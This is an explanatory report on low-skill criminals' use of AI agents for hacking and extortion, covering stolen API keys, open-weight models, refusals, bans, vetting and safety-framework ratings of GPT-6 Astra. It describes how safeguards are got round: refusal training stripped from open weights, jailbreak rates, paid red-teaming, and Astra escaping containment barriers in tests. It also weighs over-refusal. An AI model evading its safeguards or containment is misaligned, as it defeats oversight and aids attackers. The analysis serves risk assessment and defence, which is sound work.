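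An operator whose account is closed needs another account or another model. Agents make the interruption less disruptive because they can keep written records. The group that included two Hunan undergraduates saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, so each session could resume where the last had stopped. State-linked groups can also assign staff to open new accounts, while a beginner working alone is more likely to buy access from someone else.

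### The market in stolen access

Much of this trade is in API keys, which let a program use a model and charge the usage to the key's owner. Anthropic found criminal groups that only steal keys and login sessions, which brokers then pass on to fraudulent resellers. A stolen key gives an attacker free use of the model and helps hide their identity, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

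Criminals also sell their own AI services, but some of these depend on commercial AI products. Google Threat Intelligence Group investigated an underground toolkit that its sellers advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI for cybercrime, and found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini, joined together with open-source software. Google concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones instead.

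This gives AI companies more control than the advertising suggests. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the toolkit, and every customer of the toolkit would have lost access to Gemini at once. But Google couldn't cut off the other companies' models. Open-weight models have also improved a lot since Google's February report, so a seller starting today has less reason to depend on a commercial provider.

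Buyers can't trust the sellers either. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' account details to sell to other resellers. An experienced user might notice that the answers were worse than they should be, but a beginner probably wouldn't. This market may therefore work badly for low-skill actors, even though they have the most reason to use it.

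### How far behind are open-weight models?

A provider can close accounts and cancel stolen keys, but it can do nothing about a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer. AISI explains that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. Users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The least skilled attacker in the known cases used an agent that someone else had already modified so it wouldn't refuse.

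The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best public closed models in general ability, and probably five to seven months behind in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the general gap by finding when a public closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight one. The research group Epoch AI tracks the general gap in *Open-weight models* and the hacking gap in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The newest hacking result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three practice networks with stronger security than AISI's older ones.

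| Source | Date | Ability | Leading open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Average of several | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months (June to November) |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

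The gap was 64 days when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka also points out that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between open-weight models and the best existing models is probably longer.

Much of closed models' remaining lead in hacking seems to come from reliability. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that closed models lead more in staying on course through a long operation and adapting to setbacks than in basic security knowledge. The British and American governments' testers got similar results in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, finished the 32-step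 test The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

No model had finished that network before April, so an open-weight model took at most about four months to do the same, though it succeeded only once. But a model that fails nine times in ten is more useful to an expert, who can help it when it gets stuck, than to a beginner, who can only restart it. So the gap for low-skill actors may be a little longer than the one in the table.

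Hardware can add a further delay. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most people would have to rent computing power or use a hosting company that could cut them off. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. Someone who wants to run a model privately at home may have to wait that long.

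### What a few months are worth

A company that withholds a model for a year gets the full benefit only until a comparable open-weight model appears, perhaps after six months. For the rest of the year, it keeps the model's abilities only from people who can't or won't use the open-weight model, while its honest customers still can't use the withheld model.

Those first months can be useful if defenders spend them fixing vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within five months, the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks on software by itself. Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone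 fixes it and users install the fix, so the number found overstates how much safer the software became.

Fixing a flaw can even help attackers for a while. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn a web browser's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Even a long head start for defenders is of limited use if updates take weeks to reach people.

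AI companies still had a head start in July 2026, and so had something to withhold. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, failed that month to produce the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 software flaws, while the best closed models succeeded on an average of 20. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, was therefore premature in arguing in June that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be limited to well-meaning users. He took this to be the view of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and agreed with it. But he was right about the trend, since anyone can now download much of the ability that Anthropic restricted in April. The same argument will probably return with each stronger model.

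### Refusals, detection and bans

Refusals block some requests, but it is harder to tell whether they stop an operation. Half of the participants who had AI in RAND's trial met a refusal, and many carried on. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-based group that used Gemini several days a week to support its intrusions. Gemini refused to build the prohibited tools the group asked for, but still helped with research and fixing code. Nobody outside the group knows whether it gave up on those tools or got them elsewhere.

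How often people get past safeguards depends on the model. Fasano and colleagues did so in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts on GLM-5.3, but in none of the same attempts on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but government testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks, so it doesn't seem that a competitor invented the weakness.

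The best evidence that strong safeguards work comes from comparing Anthropic's models. Anthropic now blocks prohibited requests to its most capable models as they arrive, such as requests to develop ransomware or copy out large amounts of stolen data. All the hacking operations in its September report used older or smaller models.

Attackers might have had less access to the stronger models. Mythos Preview was restricted from the start, and Claude Fable 5 had been public for less than three months by the end of August. Attackers may also have found the older models good enough, and Anthropic can't count misuse it doesn't notice. The difference still suggests that the blocking has some effect, but we can't tell from it how large the effect is.

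Bans usually come later, after the company has noticed a pattern. Anthropic banned the person who extorted 17 organisations, but by then the data had been stolen. A ban can still protect later victims, and it forces the operator to spend time or money on replacing their access. Bans are less effective against anyone who already has another means of access. Some ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys as soon as they had stolen them. Even the low-skill attacker whose logs OALABS Research recovered had collected several other people's agent installations.

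### Identity checks and trusted access

A company that can't tell which requests are malicious can try to vet its customers instead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Anthropic also runs a verification programme that lets defenders continue work its safeguards might otherwise block. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model for security teams, introduced in November 2026, that the company trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets.

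Nobody has measured how many attackers these programmes keep out. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies to reach an unreleased Claude model never got access to it. Anthropic reports that other groups have also tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Attackers can try to steal access from any organisation that has it, so a large programme is harder to protect than a small one.

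An identity check can also approve the wrong person. The same Russian-speaking criminal had collected verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, so the checks there hadn't stopped someone with practice. A state can set up a real company with real employees. These measures are therefore likely to work best against low-skill actors, who have no organisation to register and may not know how to pass as one.

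### Delaying release

Z.ai chose a much shorter delay than Anthropic had, giving GLM-5.3 to selected security partners for two weeks before publishing the weights. It also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, according to a Reuters story by Baptista and Chen. The screening and monitoring cover only the copies that Z.ai runs itself, so anyone who downloads the model gets just the trained refusals, which are the easiest safeguard to remove. Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but it is very little time to fix the software that the model could attack.

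In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the same essay also announced a separate delay in training. Amodei argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on its developers' safeguards. That is true of Anthropic's models, but the pause can't improve other developers' safeguards.

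It is too early to measure what the pause has achieved. While it lasts, it can stop Anthropic from adding to the risk by releasing a stronger model to the public, but it doesn't make today's models safer. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released earlier that month, was still the strongest public model in Raschka's comparison on 3 December.

The pause might also slow open-weight developers down. Companies and researchers around the world have tried to copy Gemini's abilities by collecting its answers and training other models on them, and Google Threat Intelligence Group counted more than 100,000 prompts in a single attempt. If open-weight developers depend heavily on such copying, they would fall further behind, because they can't easily copy a model that the public can't use. If they mostly make progress by themselves, the pause would have little effect.

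### The case against refusing too much

Broad refusals probably stop some casual misuse. A person who is curious or angry but has no particular plan may lose interest when the model refuses. Refusals have also become more common, at least in OpenAI's tests of its own models.

Withholding help is difficult because defenders ask for many of the same things as attackers. Someone testing their own company's network needs to find its weaknesses and check whether an attacker could use them. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that one Chinese group's requests made it hard to tell a routine security assessment from preparation for an attack.

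Even an accurate filter will mostly stop honest people if few users are malicious. Imagine that a model receives a million security requests and that 1% of them are malicious (all the figures here are invented). A filter that blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the honest ones would stop:

10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000 malicious requests

990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500 honest requests

About 85% of the blocked requests would come from honest users. A company can block fewer of these users by blocking only the clearest cases, but then more attackers get through. Verification lets the company relax the filter for defenders who qualify and keep it strict for everyone else.

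But verification may not reach the defenders who most need help. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

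Delangue's argument is convincing for organisations with security staff who can use a new model straight away, as Hugging Face did. Papadatos is probably right about most other organisations, which are the targets a low-skill criminal would choose. But refusals by closed models won't protect a hospital from someone who uses an open-weight model, and they may slow down the people trying to secure the hospital.

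Attackers and defenders are also sometimes the same people. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies they had also broken into and extorted. A verification programme based only on applicants' records of reported flaws might have admitted this person.

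## How do safety assessments turn the evidence into a judgement of risk?

AI companies mostly judge misuse risk in two steps. They decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and then whether its safeguards are strong enough for release. Test results inform both decisions, but neither requires an estimate of how many low-skill actors would misuse the model or how much damage they would do. Some researchers try to estimate both, but their results are very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many people attempt these crimes.

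### Whose skill do the thresholds assume?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of misuse it tracks. High means a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical means it could create a new kind of risk.

| Threshold | Assumed user | Help that counts | Protections that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | A novice with basic relevant training | Meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Strong security, and strong misuse safeguards before release |
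| Biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enabling a new and highly dangerous threat, or completing the whole process without a person | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate protections |
| Cyber, High | Not specified | Removing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | As for biology, plus protections against the model itself misbehaving in large-scale internal use |
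| Cyber, Critical | Someone with only a high-level goal, or nobody | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate protections |

The novice assumed in the biology threshold already has some relevant training, so the threshold doesn't cover what a complete beginner could do. Gains are measured against a fixed 2021 baseline so that they don't shrink as AI spreads. With a moving baseline, a new model could look safe merely because last year's model was already dangerous.

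The Critical cyber threshold comes closest to describing a user without expertise, because the user only has to state a goal. But it also requires that the model can attack hardened targets, so a model that let beginners break into thousands of badly maintained companies would probably reach High and might never reach Critical.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It divides cyber ability into three tiers. It does name a user for the second tier, which a model reaches by giving substantial uplift to "small organizations". The third tier is almost identical to the Critical threshold.

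Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, bases its misuse thresholds on whether a model's help would add to the expected harm at a severe scale. For weapons, the assumed users have low to medium resources, while the cyber threshold specifies no user. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these thresholds, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Expected harm depends on how many people act and what they achieve, so this wording is closer to a real estimate of risk than OpenAI's descriptions of what a model can do, but it is also harder to test.

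Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds as the centre of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy matched each level of capability with required protections, and that Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place. In the May 2025 version, the first weapons threshold concerned people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. That version set no threshold for cyberattacks and listed them as a capability to investigate.

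Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and published risk reports, with a procedure for outside review. In a risk report, the company can weigh evidence that doesn't fit a threshold, such as what criminals have actually done. This also gives the company more room for judgement than a rule requiring a certain protection for a certain ability.

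These commitments can also depend on competitors. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Open-weight models are a few months behind in hacking, so OpenAI could face that choice fairly often.

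### Crimes too small to count

Most crimes that low-skill actors have committed with agents are too small to reach these thresholds. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal document sets a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

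The criminal who extorted 17 organisations with Claude Code sometimes demanded more than $500,000. If all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the lower threshold. A thousand such criminals could cause billions of dollars of damage without any one incident coming close to that threshold. The thresholds are therefore a poor guide to the cumulative harm from ordinary crime.

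Neither OpenAI document sets a separate threshold for extortion. The legal one mentions it under loss of control, where a model extorts someone on its own initiative. A person's use of an agent for extortion would fall under the cyber tiers if it involved hacking. One of OpenAI's examples for the lowest cyber tier is a campaign that affects several organisations, so the 17 extortions might not have reached a higher tier.

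These policies have not covered manipulation consistently. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025 because it did not meet the definition of severe harm. It left influence operations to its usage rules and investigators. The later legal document includes harmful manipulation but has no tiers for it, and OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework includes a manipulation threshold, which the company describes as exploratory.

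OpenAI's argument is reasonable for influence operations, because their success depends so much on finding an audience. A test of how persuasive a model is can't show whether its user has a way to reach one, such as a radio station. But monitoring detects an operation only once it has started, and it doesn't cover open-weight models that people run themselves.

Planning a shooting or a vehicle attack also falls outside the thresholds, though companies still try to stop models from helping. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, Astra refused 98.3% of the most serious requests about violence in tests designed to trick earlier models, compared with 48.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model fails such a test, OpenAI may retrain it, but the failure doesn't trigger the special protections that come with High or Critical.

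### How GPT-6 Astra became "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, and it released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the announcement.

In the automated tests, which came first, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected the score was too high because the model might have seen some of these flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI then built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody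 had reported.

Other tests gave similar results. Astra got through 10 of 22 barriers modelled on those OpenAI uses to contain software, while GPT-5.6 Sol got through one. With four attempts at each problem, Astra fully solved 99.2% of a set that required working out how programs function without their source code, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of these tests can show that Astra meets the Critical definition, which concerns attacking real, hardened systems without human help. OpenAI's own experts therefore gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and asked it to break into both. The experts could supervise for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that its copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public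 version in another 12 hours. It also broke through the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

The user's knowledge contributed almost nothing to the attacks themselves, but OpenAI supplied the source code, research tools, up to 64 helper agents and a model without its usual restrictions. A low-skill actor could probably write the opening request but would struggle to obtain what OpenAI supplied.

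The outside evidence is more mixed. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's solutions involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

To meet the Critical definition, a model must either succeed against "many" hardened critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. OpenAI describes two successes in detail against products it considers hardened, and Irregular found many successes against targets it considered less than fully hardened. These results seem enough to justify treating Astra as Critical, but they don't clearly satisfy every word of the first condition. AISI's Zero Energy result,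 published three months later, is better evidence for the second.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and other evidence, makes what the company calls a "holistic judgment" and sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A committee of the board oversees the process. The company can also treat a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule out that the model has done so. This makes sense when missing a dangerous ability would be much worse than raising a false alarm, but it means a rating may reflect caution as much as proof that the model has the ability.

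The Critical rating also tested whether OpenAI would follow its own rules. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development until it had specified protections that met a Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described that update as future work.

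OpenAI paused part of its frontier training for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place, but continued smaller training runs and tests. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these steps satisfied the halt rule, because the 2025 framework did not define the Critical standard.

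### From a rating to a release

The Critical rating describes what Astra can do without restrictions. OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards would keep that ability from people who might misuse it. The company considered scenarios such as an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, and asked whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort each one required. It looked at both small and well-resourced operations.

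On tasks that require showing that a flaw can be exploited, Astra completed 2.4% with the standard safeguards for ordinary customers and 92% with the settings for approved defenders in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. A low-skill actor with an ordinary account would therefore get very little help with such tasks, unless they got around the safeguards or took over a defender's account.

OpenAI hired four private companies to look for ways around the safeguards. The testers could see which layer had blocked each request, which an ordinary attacker can't, and they found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The company's own automated search did find ways to get help with attacks, and OpenAI added protections against those methods. Part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics processor time.

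This suggests that most beginners could not find a new method by themselves, but it doesn't show that no method exists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes weaknesses in the safeguards of every system the Institute tested. Experts needed 40 times more effort to get past one model's safeguards than those of another model released six months earlier. That extra effort protects against beginners only until somebody shares a method that anyone can reuse. OpenAI includes such methods in its threat model.

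OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It has published a summary of its reasoning but keeps the full safeguards report private, partly because the details could help attackers. The 2025 framework sets no probability below which a risk is small enough, so two careful reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether to release the model.

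### Rating help for novices without any novices

The biology rating in the same system card shows how much a rating can depend on the scoring rule. OpenAI's High threshold is about helping novices, but in the four main tests the model answered questions about laboratory problems by itself. OpenAI set a warning score for each test based on how human experts had done.

| Test | Warning score | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
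|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's actual answers passed the warning score on two tests, or three if every refusal counts as correct. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses may still know the answer. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but it assumes that Astra would have got every refused question right. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, and it accepts that practical laboratory trials could change this conclusion.

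The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure, compared with non-experts using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). But in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, chatbots did not clearly help novices finish their tasks.

Amazon's researchers tried to make the decision depend less on judgement by fixing their criteria in advance. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, they report that some of the AI's instructions in all four fields were comparable to an expert's, but that the non-experts' attack plans had a confirmed material improvement in only one.

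A company that relied on the quality of the instructions might have raised the alarm in all four fields, while one that required a confirmed improvement would have raised it in only one. Neither rule is obviously right, because the first will produce more false alarms and the second may miss a real effect, particularly in a small trial. Amazon's researchers could not remove judgement altogether, because somebody still had to decide how large an improvement matters and grade plans that nobody would carry out.

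### Multiplying people, attempts and losses

Thresholds concern what a model can do or help someone do. To estimate the harm that follows, researchers need to know how many people would try, how often, how many attempts would work and what each success would cost. A simple model multiplies them:

expected loss = N × A × p × L

Here N is the number of people or groups, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the average loss from a successful attempt. Researchers calculate the total with and without AI, and the difference is the risk that AI adds.

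Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divided each type of attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Test scores can't provide these numbers directly, so the researchers asked experts what a given score on a security benchmark would mean for each estimate. They also used language models to simulate experts and produce more estimates.

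The experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people give their estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Each estimate comes with a range. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses. Barrett and colleagues found that AI increased the risk, but describe their estimates as significantly uncertain. They argue that publishing the numbers at least lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

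An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose 1,000 people make two attempts each, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $100,000:

1,000 × 2 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $10 million

Suppose each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some will tend to cancel out, and the combined error is a factor of about 3^√4, or 9, in either direction. The loss could then be anywhere from about $1.1 million to $90 million. If all four errors go the same way, the factor is 3^4, or 81, and the range is about $120,000 to $810 million. This could easily happen if the experts share a belief that AI is overhyped, or that it is about to transform crime.

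Experts have been wrong in both directions. Specialists and forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial, while AISI did not expect a model to solve Zero Energy so soon. These were mistakes about tests with clear results. The number of people willing to commit a crime is harder to estimate, and there will be no clear result to check the estimate against.

Linking risk to benchmark scores also stops working when models get full marks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest setting, so a later, more dangerous model could not score higher. The experts would then need a harder test and new estimates.

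These models are more reliable for comparisons in which the uncertain numbers stay the same. If AI doubles the success rate and changes nothing else, it doubles the expected loss whether there are 100 attackers or 100,000. But the number of attackers does affect the comparison if AI also attracts new ones, or if an assessor wants to know which group poses more risk.

### Which improvement adds the most harm?

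Consider again an attack of five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success.

| Change (invented figures) | Calculation | Whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5^5 | 3.1% |
| One step becomes certain | 0.5^4 | 6.25% |
| Every step rises to 90% | 0.9^5 | 59% |

Perfect help with one of the five steps only doubles the success rate, while good but imperfect help with all five raises it nineteenfold. This is one reason agents could matter more than chatbots. Agents can improve every step they carry out, whereas chatbots mostly helped novices with the early steps. Assessors who test each skill separately and see only moderate gains could miss a large increase in the overall success rate.

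The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and they often aren't. If half of all companies were so careless that every step worked, and the other half so careful that every step failed, each step would still succeed at 50% of companies, but the whole attack would also succeed at 50%, rather than 3%. In real attacks, an intruder who finds one careless mistake will probably find others, so multiplying the average success rates may make a long attack look harder than it is.

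The number of attempts can also change which group an assessor should worry about. In the next example, also invented, AI multiplies the success rate of novices by five and that of skilled groups by only 1.25.

| Group | Attempts | Success rate | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices, one attempt each | 1,000 | 1% to 5% | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 20 skilled groups, 50 attempts each | 1,000 | 40% to 50% | 400 | 500 | 100 |
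| 10,000 novices, one attempt each | 10,000 | 1% to 5% | 100 | 500 | 400 |

The skilled groups account for more of the added harm if there are 1,000 novices, but the novices account for more if there are 10,000. The two contributions are equal at 2,500 novices, so the ranking depends on how many novices there are, which no test of the model can measure. If the extra 9,000 novices try only because AI makes the crime seem possible, the added harm from novices is even larger, because without AI there would have been 10 successes instead of 100.

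The ranking can change again when the loss per success differs. If a novice's success costs the victim $50,000 and a skilled group's costs $1 million, the 10,000 novices add $20 million in losses and the 20 skilled groups add $100 million. A government that wants to limit total losses might worry more about the skilled groups, while the police would see a much larger increase in victims from the novices.

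Companies therefore need different evidence for different decisions. A trial with novices can help estimate p for one group, and a test without defenders may give an upper limit for a particular kind of target. Case reports give examples of A and L but are a poor guide to averages, because they over-represent notable attacks. None of these sources provides N, the number of people who would try. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that its evaluations don't capture every factor in real-world impact, and N is probably the most important one missing.

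### What recorded attacks can confirm

If AI is adding a lot of harm, some of it should appear in figures for whole populations, not only in tests and selected cases. Records of software flaws are one way to check. Clubic reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by the middle of the month, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, and finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

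A stable share of a much larger total still means that attackers exploited more flaws. If 1.4% applies to both years, they exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The share did not fall, as it should have if AI had mainly helped defenders find obscure flaws that nobody would attack. It also did not rise sharply, as it should have if attackers could now use almost any flaw as soon as it became public.

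Harm has not necessarily doubled. A criminal may use one flaw against thousands of companies and another against a single target, so the number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of the number of victims. Better detection could also raise the count, and attackers may not yet have used some of the flaws recorded in recent months. However, the figures rule out the simplest prediction, that if AI finds twice as many flaws, attackers must be exploiting a larger share of them.

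Verizon's 2026 breach report found that people misusing Claude mostly asked about well-known techniques. This is some evidence that AI will spread existing methods, which in a risk model could mean more attackers, more attempts or a higher success rate for beginners. But the finding is based on what people asked an AI to do, so it can't show how many breaches followed.

Even a perfect count of successful attacks would not show who carried them out. In the invented example, the 20 skilled groups have 500 successes in total, and so do the 10,000 novices. Someone who saw only the victims could not tell whether AI had made a few professionals somewhat better or given thousands of beginners a small chance of success.
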